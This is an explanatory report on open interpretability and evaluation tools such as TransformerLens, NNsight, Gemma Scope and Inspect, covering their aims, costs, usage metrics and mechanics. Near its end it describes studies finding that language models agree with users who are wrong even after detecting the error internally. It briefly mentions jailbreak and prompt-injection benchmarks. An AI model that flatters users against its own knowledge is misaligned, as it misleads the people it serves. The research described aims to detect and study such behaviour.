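# Open Interpretability and Evaluation Tools Since 2022: Who Used Them, Who Maintained Them and Whether They Sped Up Safety Research

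## What was released, and what was each tool meant to make easier?

Open interpretability and evaluation tools are software, trained components and websites that researchers can use for free to examine and test language models. Most of the well-known ones date from 2022 or later. A single researcher started one of them, and others came from universities, non-profit groups, companies such as Google DeepMind and Alibaba, and a British government institute. Nearly all the makers hoped a common tool would speed up other people's research, and several gave AI safety as their reason.

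### Looking inside a model, and testing it from outside

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. When someone types a sentence, the model converts it layer by layer into temporary numbers, called activations, and computes the next word from the last of them. Unlike the parameters, the activations change with every input.

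Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. Customers of a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, send text to the company's servers and get text back, so they can't see the model's internal activations. The interpretability tools in this history need those activations, so they work on open-weight models.

Interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from what happens inside it. The main obstacle, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), is that a neuron is active for many unrelated things, rather than standing for one thing as researchers had hoped. One response is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These directions, called latents, often match concepts people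 can name. For example, one latent in Gemma Scope seems to respond to idioms, including the "socks" in "knock their socks off". A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it uses sparse latents to imitate the computation of one model component.

An evaluation is a repeatable test of what a model can do or tends to do, with a rule for scoring it. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works on closed models too. The simplest sort is the question-answering benchmark, a fixed list of questions with known answers. Even this is hard to score. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and that the best automatic tools for judging whether two wordings mean the same thing are themselves language models. Most test designers avoid this problem by using multiple choice,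 which lets the software compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options. Many companies' interfaces hide those probabilities, so testers of closed models have to extract the answer from generated text, which adds noise.

In an agent evaluation, the model gets a task, some tools and a sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment where it can act. It may run commands, read the error messages and try again, and it is scored on what it achieved, such as whether it fixed a bug in a real program. Somebody has to build the sandbox and keep the model's actions inside it. Allaire wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that agent benchmarks had historically been "time consuming and complex to set up and run".

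### What an infrastructure bet is

An infrastructure bet is effort spent on a shared tool in the expectation that other people's later research will justify it. The people who build the tool give up whatever else they could have found out or built in the same time. Lin (2025) described a small bet of this kind in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*. The team behind Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the insides of language models, put most major changes on hold for two months to prepare the code for release.

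For such a bet to succeed, four things have to happen in order. Someone builds a tool that works. People outside the team adopt it, which is what "uptake" means here. The tool then saves those people work or lets them run an experiment they could not have run before. As a result, safety research is done sooner or better.

A tool can be announced before anyone can use it. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a public release of autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, but promised the code and weights for "the coming months". People can also adopt a tool without much research coming of it. Neuronpedia began in 2023 partly as an online game in which players wrote explanations of what individual neurons do. According to Lin, it collected over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's, but the team closed the game in early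 2024 because it served only one part of one research question.

The last link is the hardest to check, because a tool can save a lot of work that has little to do with safety. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) accompanied a set of autoencoders for Alibaba's models. Some of its demonstrations concern safety, such as detecting toxic text. Others show how to fix product defects, such as a model slipping Chinese into English answers or repeating itself endlessly.

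In an example with invented round numbers, a tool takes one person a year of work, about 50 weeks, and saves each later project two weeks. It takes 25 projects to recover the time spent. If only one project in five concerns safety, it takes 125 projects to save that much time for safety research. If half of the safety users would have found a decent substitute anyway, it takes 250. This last adjustment accounts for the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the tool not been released. The calculation leaves out experiments that nobody could have run without the tool, and some releases were meant entirely to make such experiments possible.

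### Four kinds of release and what they cost

A code library is software that researchers install and call from their own programs. TransformerLens, the best-known library for interpretability, gives them hooks, which are points in a model's code where they can read or change activations. Building and maintaining a library mostly takes engineers' time, and the work continues because new models keep appearing and each may need new code. In April 2024, Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, became the part-time maintainer of TransformerLens, responsible for fixing, reviewing and updating it. He found outside contributions that had waited a long time for a reply, and the project merged about 30 of them in his first month. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer wrote that he expected the problem of supporting new models to "grow exponentially".

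The library is free to download, but users must learn it, find hardware to run it on and sometimes rewrite their work. Meyer warned that code written for version 1.0 might not run under version 1.17. TransformerLens' *Getting Started* explains that the library uses one common implementation for many slightly different models. Users can therefore run an analysis written for one model on another by changing the model's name, but the common implementation makes the underlying code difficult to read.

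Trained components, such as autoencoders, need most of their resources at the start, in the form of computing. To train the more than 400 autoencoders in the first Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind used about 15% of the computing that had gone into training Gemma 2 9B, the larger of the two models covered in full, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) involved about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters. Few academic groups could pay for this themselves. Users get the autoencoders free, but need a machine that can run the model alongside them. Each autoencoder fits one location in one model, so when Google moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, the interpretability team had to train a new suite. Users also inherit the maker's mistakes. Google DeepMind said that its newer training method "resolves certain flaws discovered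 in Gemma Scope".

A hosted service runs on its operator's computers, and users reach it through a browser or a few lines of code. It is the cheapest kind of tool to try. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes tools for testing ideas about models with "no setup and no GPU" (GPUs are the expensive chips these models run on). The operator pays for servers and staff for as long as the service lasts. *Announcing Neuronpedia* reported one year of funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, and one person working full-time on engineering, design and product.

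Hosting is most useful for models that are too big for most laboratories to run. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) noted in *NNsight and NDIF* that a model with 530 billion parameters takes up a terabyte of GPU memory before any experiment begins. Their solution combines NNsight, a library for writing experiments, with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which runs those experiments on large models that it has already loaded and that many researchers share. The US National Science Foundation supports NDIF. Users don't have to load the models themselves, but they depend on the operator's choice of models and its continued grant funding.

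The makers of a test collection have to implement each test carefully. Biderman and colleagues list pitfalls such as a single five-option question in ARC, a set of school science questions that otherwise have four options each. In MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, averaging over all questions rather than over subjects changes the result by several percentage points. A ready-made version saves users this work, but they have to trust somebody else's choices, which can greatly affect scores. On the easier part of ARC, the model GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% with one common way of posing the questions and 26.5%, roughly what guessing would give, with another.

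### The main releases

Several releases combine more than one kind of tool. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released the *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, usually called "lm-evaluation-harness". It is both a collection of over 60 academic benchmarks and an evaluation framework, which is software that runs many evaluations on many models in a consistent way. The British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, released the two separately, with Inspect as the framework and Inspect Evals as the collection. In 2025, Anthropic released a library for drawing attribution graphs, which partially map the steps a model took to reach an output. Neuronpedia hosts the pages where people explore these graphs.

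| Date | Release | Maker | Kind | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (wide adoption after 2022) | lm-evaluation-harness | EleutherAI | Code library and collection of tests | Run any benchmark on any model, with results that others can reproduce |
| August 2022 | TransformerLens | Neel Nanda | Code library | Shorten the wait between an idea for an experiment and its result |
| Summer 2023; code in March 2025 | Neuronpedia | Johnny Lin and collaborators | Hosted service, later also code | Speed up interpretability research |
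| May 2024 | Inspect | UK AI Safety Institute | Code library | Give governments, companies and academics a consistent approach to safety evaluations |
| July 2024 | NNsight and NDIF | Northeastern University and partners | Code library and hosted service | Open the internals of very large open-weight models to researchers who cannot host them |
| July 2024 | Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind | Trained components | Enable more ambitious interpretability research on Gemma 2 |
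| November 2024 | Inspect Evals | UK AI Safety Institute, Arcadia Impact and Vector Institute | Collection of tests | End duplicated work on implementing evaluations |
| May 2025 | Circuit-tracing library | Anthropic and Decode Research | Code library with a hosted front end | Let outsiders trace the internal steps behind an output |
| December 2025 | Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | Trained components | Help safety researchers study complex behaviour in all sizes of Gemma 3 |
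| April 2026 | Qwen-Scope | Qwen Team, Alibaba | Trained components | Support interpretability research and practical model development |

Releases went on after that; Neuronpedia introduced a new piece of software for running interpretability experiments in August 2026.

The tools grouped together as "safety tools" had different purposes. The AI Safety Institute (2024) presented Inspect as a way to strengthen safety testing around the world. Nanda's motives for building TransformerLens were more personal. He wanted to make research "feel like play", according to an early description of the library, which also includes the complaint that people can build programs that speak English without knowing how they work. He had left Anthropic's interpretability team, where he had an internal tool called Garcon, and as an independent researcher he became "extremely frustrated by the state of open source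 tooling", as he wrote in his note for TransformerLens. He based much of the library's design on Garcon. TransformerLens therefore gave the public in 2022 some of what Anthropic's staff already had, and was most likely to benefit people outside such companies. Alibaba Cloud advertised Qwen-Scope's 14 sets of autoencoders for seven models as a way to improve models as well as interpret them.

### Why people expected the bets to pay, or to fail

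One reason to expect shared tools to speed up research is that they could reduce duplicated work. Allaire described organisations that each kept their own versions of the same benchmarks, with little peer review. If fifty teams need the same software, one can build it and the other forty-nine can work on something else. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues added that researchers in other sciences have pooled money for instruments and databases that no single group could afford. They also reviewed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 still studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, although far better open-weight models had become available. They suspected that engineering and infrastructure were part of what kept researchers from using the better models.

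Pessimists expect tools to age quickly and to pull people towards whatever the tools make easy. Some of the best evidence for this comes from toolmakers. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain lm-evaluation-harness, wrote that changes in the field can make today's best practices obsolete within a year or two. A public leaderboard that ran on their software also gave developers a reason to tune models to its question format, and they saw developers do this, down to the separator characters, without improving the abilities that the tests were supposed to measure.

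The survey figure fits this view too. Nanda was right to tell newcomers that they could solve important problems with a small model in a free online notebook, and he built his library around models in the style of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Some of the 60.6% may have studied weak models because they could not study strong ones, and others because good tools made weak ones convenient, but a count of papers cannot separate the two groups.

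A tool's value therefore depends largely on whether its users would have chosen the same questions without it. Google DeepMind said it hoped to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research". The autoencoders save researchers a very large computing bill, whether or not they already wanted to study a model of that size. But those who pick Gemma 2 only because the autoencoders exist may find that the safety problem they want to study barely appears in it.

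## How can the use of a free research tool be measured?

People can install free tools such as TransformerLens and Inspect without registering, so the tools' makers mostly don't know who uses them. They estimate use from package downloads, stars on GitHub (the website where most of these projects keep their code), other software that depends on the tool, citations in papers, code from outside contributors, and the names of organisations that have adopted it. All of these measures miss some users, and most also count things that aren't use.

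### Downloads

The libraries in this history are Python packages, and people usually install them from PyPI, the public index of Python software. Whenever a computer fetches a package file, PyPI logs the time, the version and the installing program, and several websites add up the entries. A download therefore shows that a machine fetched a file once, but not whether a person asked for the file or ran the software.

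PyPI does not show download totals on its own pages. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls them "highly inaccurate" and "not particularly useful". Some errors make the count too low. The standard installer, pip, saves a copy of each package it downloads, so a researcher who reinstalls the same version on the same laptop usually adds nothing to the count. Some organisations also run a mirror, their own copy of the index, and PyPI has no record of how many people install from it.

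Mirrors can also push the count up, because they fetch every new release whether or not anyone wants it. PyPI Stats' *FAQs* suggests that they hide real users of popular packages and inflate the figures for obscure ones, so the count for a small research tool may be too high. Estève's 2025 talk *PyPI in the face* reports that in March 2025 a new data-science package called skore had 771 downloads from one mirroring program and 306 from pip.

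For the bigger packages, automated installs are probably the main distortion in download counts. Many developers have a server reinstall and test their software after every change, a practice called continuous integration (CI). Cloud jobs often start in a fresh container, a disposable environment with no saved files, and download everything again. Estève looked at scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library with about 100 million downloads a month and about 1.2 million monthly website visitors. On one day in May 2025, more than half of the downloads came from machines running Amazon's cloud operating system. Only 10–15% carried a CI label, so excluding labelled downloads would not lower the count much. Estève's best guess was that automated cloud jobs explained the traffic, but he called this "highly hypothetical".

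In 2026, Pepy's *inspect-ai*, a page on one of the counting sites, listed 115,513,499 total downloads of Inspect, with 3,685,829 in the latest 30 days, CI included. An automated pipeline that starts 1,000 fresh containers a day and installs Inspect in each would make 30,000 installs a month. About 123 such pipelines would explain the entire monthly figure, and a handful of large organisations could be running all of them. Nobody knows how many such pipelines exist, and the same total is compatible with many thousands of individual users.

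The breakdown by version gives a small hint that some downloads are automated. Over the latest quarter, the most downloaded version of Inspect was 0.3.207, with 1.5 million downloads, although 0.3.259 was already out. Similarly, scikit-learn's most downloaded release in 2025 dated from 25 December 2021. Automated jobs fixed to an old version would produce this pattern, but so would people who are slow to update.

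A package can also be downloaded only because another package requires it. SAELens, a library for training and analysing sparse autoencoders, requires TransformerLens, so pip installs both. DepScope's *transformer-lens* (2026) listed 19,350 weekly downloads at the end of April, and DepScope's *sae-lens* listed 18,241 that spring. At most, then, about 94% of TransformerLens downloads came from people who had asked for SAELens. The real share could be much lower, since an install can use a saved copy of a required package instead of downloading it again. Estève found that joblib, which scikit-learn requires, had 87 million downloads in May 2025, while scikit-learn itself had 102 million. If every scikit-learn install had downloaded both, joblib would have had at least as many downloads as scikit-learn.

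Estève thought it fair to cite download figures in a grant application, but misleading to use them to compare two packages or to attribute a rise in downloads to something the maintainers did. That seems right for the tools in this report. A large count is good evidence that somebody's systems run the software regularly, but poor evidence of how many researchers use it.

### Stars and dependent repositories

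A GitHub star is a bookmark that a logged-in user adds to a project by clicking a button. Each account can give a project only one, and a server that repeatedly reinstalls a package does not raise the count. But giving a star takes little effort, and people can campaign for stars or buy them. The Linux Foundation's *Linaria*, a statistics page for an unrelated software project, carries a warning that star counts "can be artificially inflated". Many users never give a star, and those who stop using a tool have little reason to remove theirs.

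Stars are therefore closer to a measure of attention than of use. Ecosyste.ms' *nnsight* recorded 155 stars for NNsight in June 2024, and Good First Issue's *ndif-team repositories* recorded 951 in mid-2026, about six times as many. Some of the people who starred the library must have run experiments with it, but the star count doesn't show how many.

A dependent repository is a public code project that lists the tool among the software it needs. This is better evidence, because somebody wrote a program that won't run properly without the tool. A count of these repositories still includes abandoned experiments and projects that hardly use the package. It leaves out private code, which probably means most work inside companies and governments, and any public project the tracking site hasn't indexed. In June 2024, Ecosyste.ms listed one repository that depended on NNsight, and the package had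 2,970 downloads that month, but neither figure is a believable number of users.

Two other tools have older counts. Ecosyste.ms found 252 repositories and 15 packages that depended on lm-evaluation-harness in May 2024. Around 2025, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali wrote on Manifund, a website where donors fund small projects, that over 500 public repositories relied on TransformerLens. He named Meta, Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research among their owners. The last three work on AI safety, which makes his comment more useful for this history than a total alone. He was, however, urging people to donate to the library's upkeep.

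### Citations, contributors and named adopters

A citation count is the number of papers that list a tool, or the paper announcing it, among their references. It includes papers that mention the tool only as background and misses papers that used it without citing it. Uncited use seems to be common. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (Mockus, 2026) reviews the evidence, including a 2016 study by Howison and Bullard in which only 65% of 90 biology articles mentioned any software and fewer than half of the 286 mentions were formal citations. Authors who do cite a tool can also cite it inconsistently, as with the statistics package lme4, which papers cited in more than 100 different forms.

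Biologists' citation habits may not carry over to machine learning, where papers more often link to code. But in any field, a library can go uncited when people use it through another library. A researcher who uses TransformerLens only through SAELens may cite only SAELens or the autoencoders.

Outside contributors are people beyond the original team whose code the maintainers have accepted. They almost certainly use the tool, and they care enough to fix it. Snyk's *transformer-lens* listed 90 contributors in September 2024, but it did not separate insiders from outsiders, or people who had corrected a spelling from people who had worked on the tool for a year. The number also depends on whether someone is available to review submissions. When Meyer cleared the backlog at TransformerLens, outsiders had already done the work and had been waiting for a reviewer. AI agents now write part of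 the code too. According to a census that Mockus reports, their share of code changes in projects that had adopted them rose from 1.6% to 6.7% in a single quarter.

Most users never contribute anything, so this measure is best for judging whether a project could survive without its founders.

Named adopters are organisations that have said they use a tool, or whose use the toolmaker has announced. EleutherAI's *A framework for evaluating language models* lists NVIDIA and Cohere among "dozens of organizations" that use lm-evaluation-harness internally, and adds that the tool has featured in "hundreds of papers". Inspect's makers also publicise its adopters, which include governments and AI companies. Such lists can reveal use inside companies that public counts would miss, but they don't show whether one employee or a whole department uses the tool. They may also be out of date, because a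 toolmaker has little reason to remove a well-known organisation that has stopped using the tool, and they omit organisations that keep their use private.

### The latest counts

The figures below come from sites that count downloads differently. Pepy counts downloads by every installer, while the PyPI Stats site quoted above counts only those made with pip, and Estève noted that Pepy's numbers are higher. DepScope, a service that rates packages for AI agents, doesn't explain how it gets its weekly figures. The Inspect Evals numbers come from *Best Alternatives to inspect-ai*, a page on a different site also called PyPI Stats, and may include downloads by CI systems and mirrors.

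| Tool | Downloads | GitHub stars | Dependent public repositories | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | 19,350 a week (April 2026) | 1,418 (September 2024) | Over 500 (about 2025) | DepScope; Snyk; Manifund |
| SAELens | 18,241 a week (spring 2026) | — | — | DepScope |
| NNsight | 6,807 a week (March 2026) | 951 (mid-2026) | 1 (June 2024) | DepScope; Good First Issue; Ecosyste.ms |
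| lm-evaluation-harness | 387,619 a week (May 2026) | 12,200 (April 2026) | 252 (May 2024) | DepScope; Star History; Ecosyste.ms |
| Inspect | 3,685,829 in 30 days (2026) | — | — | Pepy |
| Inspect Evals | 455,800 a month (2026) | 687 (2026) | — | PyPI Stats |
| Gemma Scope weights | — | — | — | |

A dash means a missing figure, not zero. The star count for lm-evaluation-harness is from Star History's *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (2026).

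lm-evaluation-harness had about 57 times as many weekly downloads as NNsight, according to DepScope's *lm-eval* (2026) and *nnsight* (2026), but this doesn't mean it had 57 times as many users. A company can run the harness automatically on every new version of a model it is training, whereas people more often run interpretability experiments by hand.

The last row is empty partly because of how Google DeepMind published the autoencoders. Hugging Face, which hosts them, shows monthly downloads for many models but doesn't track them for Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 landing page. The weights are all in separate repositories, which may have their own counts. Even a complete count would miss people who explore the autoencoders on Neuronpedia, since they don't download any weights.

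### What a list of papers adds

The team behind NDIF, the service that runs experiments on large shared models, has tried to count research directly. Its public code includes a tool for this, which the team's GitHub page describes only as an "automated pipeline to discover and catalog papers citing or using NDIF/NNsight". The description doesn't explain the hard part, which is how the software distinguishes a paper that used NNsight from one that only cites it.

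NDIF also lists 32 papers on its website under the heading "Research Using NDIF", from conferences such as ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. It asks authors to cite the NNsight paper and email the team when they publish, to help it track its impact. NDIF doesn't state on the website whether the list comes from the pipeline, the emails or both.

At 6,807 downloads a week, there would be about 11,000 downloads for each of the 32 papers even if all of them had appeared within one year. But the list of papers is much more useful for judging an investment in infrastructure, because the papers contain details that download counts don't. Anyone can open a paper and see who wrote it, whether they belong to the NDIF team, which model they studied and whether the question concerned safety. The methods section may also show whether they needed the hosted service or could have run the experiment on their own machine.

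The list contains only work that ended in a paper, so it leaves out students who learned the library and moved on, projects that failed, and research that companies kept private. NDIF also has an interest in a long list, because it is publicly funded and must justify its costs. A paper that used NNsight might have appeared just as soon with another library.

### How well the measures agree

A funder could use stars, citations or dependent repositories almost interchangeably if all three tracked the same underlying use. Two studies from 2026 tested how closely these measures correlate. Both used Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, which compares the order of items on two lists. It is 1 when the order is identical, around 0 when the lists are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Without ties, the formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the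 difference between an item's two ranks.

Four tools in the table have both downloads and stars. Ranked by weekly downloads, they are lm-evaluation-harness, Inspect Evals (about 106,000 when converted from the monthly figure), TransformerLens and NNsight. Ranked by stars, they are lm-evaluation-harness, TransformerLens, NNsight and Inspect Evals. The rank differences are 0, 2, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. Four tools are far too few to support a conclusion, but these rankings show what a correlation of this size looks like.

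In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied 31 safety benchmarks for language models released between November 2022 and November 2024. Twelve covered jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), 13 covered hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and 6 covered prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads). For comparison, they collected 382 non-benchmark papers on the same topics. No central record shows which benchmarks people run, so they measured adoption indirectly, by total citations, citations per day since release, total stars, stars per day, and the number of scientific fields that the citing papers came from. They excluded self-citations.

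Among the benchmarks, the correlation between stars per day and citations per day was 0.47, which the study classes as moderate. Whether benchmarks appeared more popular than other safety research also depended on the measure. A randomly chosen benchmark repository would have more stars than a randomly chosen repository from other safety research about two times in three, but the two groups did not differ significantly in citations.

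Benchmarks from better-known researchers also tended to have more citations. The correlation between a benchmark's citations per day and the h-index of its most prominent author (a score based on how often other researchers cite that person) was 0.71, higher than the correlation between citations and stars. Chu and colleagues do not claim that fame causes adoption, since prominent researchers may build better benchmarks. Still, when a tool from a famous laboratory has more citations than a similar tool from an unknown one, the difference may reflect the laboratory's fame rather than wider use. Benchmarks whose code ran without repairs also had more citations than those with no public code.

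Mockus worked on a far larger scale and mostly outside AI safety. He started from 18,247 scientific software projects and linked a near-complete copy of the world's public code to two databases of scientific papers. Only 2,025 of the projects had at least one other project depending on them. Among those, the correlation between a project's number of dependents and its number of stars was 0.36. One cryptography library had 150 stars and 9,459 dependents, while a machine-learning library had 25,422 stars and 790 dependents. Anyone using stars to decide which software to maintain would have overlooked the cryptography library.

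The correlation between dependents and citations was weaker still, and it varied with the method. When Mockus matched projects to papers that named them, he found a correlation of 0.05 across only 137 cases, too small to distinguish from zero. When he instead used the papers and other records listed by the projects as their own, he found 0.13 across 1,067 cases. A larger set of papers that name software later raised the 0.05 figure to 0.14. He concluded that the data could not yet support strong claims about how reuse relates to citation.

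This is because most of the links between papers and software are missing from his data. Mockus checked them against a collection of biomedical and economics articles in which human readers had marked every mention of software. In that collection, 65 papers mentioned free software and were also covered by his databases, but his system had linked none of them to the right project. Even perfect matching would leave out the 19.6% of marked mentions that were of proprietary programs such as Excel and SPSS, which have no public code to link to.

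The 65 failures occurred because the human readers found software in the methods sections, while Mockus's links came from abstracts, web pages and reference lists. If a pipeline like NDIF's searched only those places, it would miss a paper that mentions NNsight only in its experimental details. NDIF asks authors to send an email, which is a simple way to find some of those papers.

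## How did TransformerLens and NNsight give outsiders access to model internals?

The software that normally runs open-weight models returns only their predictions and discards the activations. PyTorch, the programming library most of these models run on, lets researchers save activations by attaching hooks, but they have to learn how each model's code is organised, write a function for every location of interest and remove the hooks afterwards. TransformerLens and NNsight both reduce this work. TransformerLens gives equivalent parts of different models the same names. NNsight keeps each model's own names and can send the experiment to a remote computer that already has the model loaded.

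### A basic experiment in TransformerLens

The user first loads a model, such as GPT-2, with one line of code that names it, then runs a prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". GPT-2 splits this prompt into ten tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds 768 numbers for each token between any two layers, as an example on NNsight's PyPI page shows. A TransformerLens function called `run_with_cache` returns the model's predictions and a cache, which is a stored copy of the activations. Each set of activations in the cache has a label, such as `blocks.0.hook_in` for the input to the first layer.

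A second function, `run_with_hooks`, lets the user change activations while the model runs. The user gives it the label of a location and a short piece of code. The model runs as usual up to that location, the code alters the numbers there, and the remaining layers compute their results from the altered numbers. The user then compares the new predictions with the old ones. This comparison matters because a model can hold information that it never uses. If an activation contains the word "Paris" in some form, but changing it has no effect on the answer, the answer probably doesn't come from there.

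Activation patching is the most common version of this experiment. It uses two prompts of the same form with different answers, such as a "clean" prompt about the Eiffel Tower and a "corrupted" one about the Colosseum. The researcher measures the model's preference by its logits, the scores it gives to every possible next token before it converts them to probabilities. In an example with invented numbers, the logit for "Paris" is 4 higher than the logit for "Rome" on the clean prompt, and 2 lower on the corrupted prompt, so the logit differences are 4 and −2. The researcher now runs the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites one activation with the one saved from the clean run. The difference rises from −2 to 1. The share of the effect that the patch restored is

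(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 0.5.

A result of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean preference. Repeating the patch at every layer and token produces a map of where the model processes the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

Several components may carry the same information, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the model's knowledge of Paris sits in that location. Patching any one of these components could restore most of the effect, while deleting any one could do almost nothing because the others make up for it. Researchers therefore often patch in both directions. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) did this to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. To suppress sycophancy, it inserted an activation from a run with a plain question into a run in which the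 user had given an opinion. To induce sycophancy, it did the reverse.

That study used PyTorch's own hooks, so researchers can do activation patching without TransformerLens. TransformerLens mainly makes experiments quicker to write and to repeat on other models.

### From one common implementation to adapters

Every architecture on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, comes with its own code. GPT-2's code stores its layers under `transformer.h`, and Llama's under `model.layers`. Until 2026, TransformerLens dealt with these differences by replacing the original code. Contributors rewrote each architecture's calculations inside one common program, HookedTransformer, and converted the downloaded parameters to fit it. The same label then referred to the same part of every supported model, so researchers could reuse code written for one model on another.

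The conversion also simplified the parameters, for instance by merging a normalisation step into the weights next to it. This made some analyses easier, but the activations no longer matched the original model's.

But somebody had to rewrite every new architecture by hand. Larson (2026) wrote in *TransformerLens 3.0* that this was the "single biggest pain point" of the earlier versions, that support for new models "lagged behind the field", and that requests for particular models kept piling up. Meyer, his predecessor as lead maintainer, wrote in a Manifund update that version 2 supported about 200 models.

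Any difference between the rewritten code and the original could also introduce errors. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* describes an example in "mixture of experts" models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A tiny numerical difference can make the model pick a different subnetwork, which then makes the difference much larger. In tests on one of these models, Mixtral, the errors in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002. That is too small to matter for most experiments, but users had to trust that somebody had checked for such errors.

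The conversion also took time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed several libraries and found that TransformerLens took about 21 seconds to load the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, compared with 6 seconds for NNsight. After loading, activation patching took a third of a second with either library.

TransformerLens 3.0, released in April 2026, instead runs the original Hugging Face code and adds an adapter. The adapter records where that code keeps each standard part, such as the attention or the normalisation, and attaches hooks there under TransformerLens' usual names. One adapter serves every model with the same architecture, so the 48 architectures supported at launch covered about 9,000 models. Researchers can still run most of their old code through a compatibility layer.

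The figure of 9,000 refers to models that have a suitable adapter, and the project keeps a separate list of those it has tested end to end. During the trial phase, when the count was almost 5,000, Meyer called it "hypothetical support". Larson described the adapters for some newer architectures as rough proofs of concept.

The new design also lacked two features that some users relied on. It no longer simplifies a model's parameters by default, so an old analysis can give different numbers if its author misses the change. At launch it also had no option for splitting a model across several GPUs. According to TransformerLens' migration guide, the developers were still working out how to do this. The release greatly increased the number of models people could study, but without that option it helped less with the very largest ones.

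### NNsight and shared remote models

NNsight ran models' original code from the start. In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, a user gives Llama 3.1 the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in one layer to 10. The model then produces a word with the opposite meaning, such as "lie" instead of "truth". This intervention takes three lines of code with NNsight, compared with six with ordinary PyTorch hooks.

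The more important difference is that NNsight turns those three lines into an intervention graph before carrying them out. As Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe it, the graph is a list of operations that also records which values each operation needs. Some connections in the graph carry values from the model to the user's experiment, and others carry altered values back. The graph can't contain loops. For example, a user can't use a value from layer 20 to change layer 5 in the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 5. When the graph is complete, NNsight attaches hooks wherever the experiment needs them, runs the model and removes the hooks.

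Since the graph describes the whole experiment, the user can save it as a file or send it elsewhere. Adding `remote=True` sends the graph to NDIF, whose servers already have the model in memory. The servers carry out the user's operations between the model's own steps and return only the values the user asked to keep. This avoids moving large amounts of data. With Petals, an earlier system for sharing big models, a user who wanted to change an activation had to download it, edit it and send it back.

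The graph also allows many people to use one copy of a model. Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool, let researchers insert any code, so each needed a separate copy to work safely. NDIF keeps experiments apart and never changes the model permanently. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the team found in tests that running an experiment remotely was faster than loading the model on a local machine.

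NNsight's mechanism has since changed. Its developer notes describe a version that extracts the user's code and runs it in a separate thread alongside the model, though users write much the same code as before.

TransformerLens has no equivalent of NDIF, so its users need a machine that can hold the model. It also works only with language models, whereas NNsight can wrap any PyTorch network, including image generators. This flexibility requires NNsight users to know each model's internal names. For example, code that refers to `transformer.h` works on GPT-2 but fails on Llama. TransformerLens is probably more convenient for a study that compares many language models of moderate size, while NDIF may be the only affordable choice for a single experiment on a very large model.

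According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, access to NDIF is free for research and teaching, but users need a US affiliation or a collaborator who has one. People elsewhere can install NNsight and run it on their own hardware. NDIF also has a website, Workbench, for people who don't want to write code. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encouraged the makers of closed models to offer similar access to model internals, and argued that this was possible without revealing the models' parameters.

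### Three studies that used TransformerLens

A circuit is a group of components that produce some behaviour. Researchers found the first circuits in language models by hand, through long series of patching experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated part of this work in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which TransformerLens lists among the research done with the library. Their method treats the model as a network of connections between components. It works backwards from the output, replacing what passes along each connection with the activation from a corrupted prompt, and drops the connection if the output hardly changes. In one test, GPT-2 had to complete a sentence with a year later than one already mentioned. The method kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

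An automatic search like this needs to read and replace activations at thousands of places, and TransformerLens' hooks are designed to do this. The study's connection to safety is indirect. GPT-2's ability to compare years is not a safety concern, but the study provided a method for later work on behaviour that matters for safety.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) used related methods to study sycophancy. When a model agrees with a user who says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may not have detected the error, or it may have detected it and agreed anyway. If it detected the error, developers might be able to monitor that internal signal.

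Pandey looked for the signal in attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Pandey first found the heads whose output differed most between true and false statements, then used different questions to find the heads whose output differed most between users who were right and users who were wrong. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, which has 208 heads, the two lists shared 13 of their top 15, compared with about one expected by chance. Across twelve models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the lists shared 40% to 87% of their top heads.

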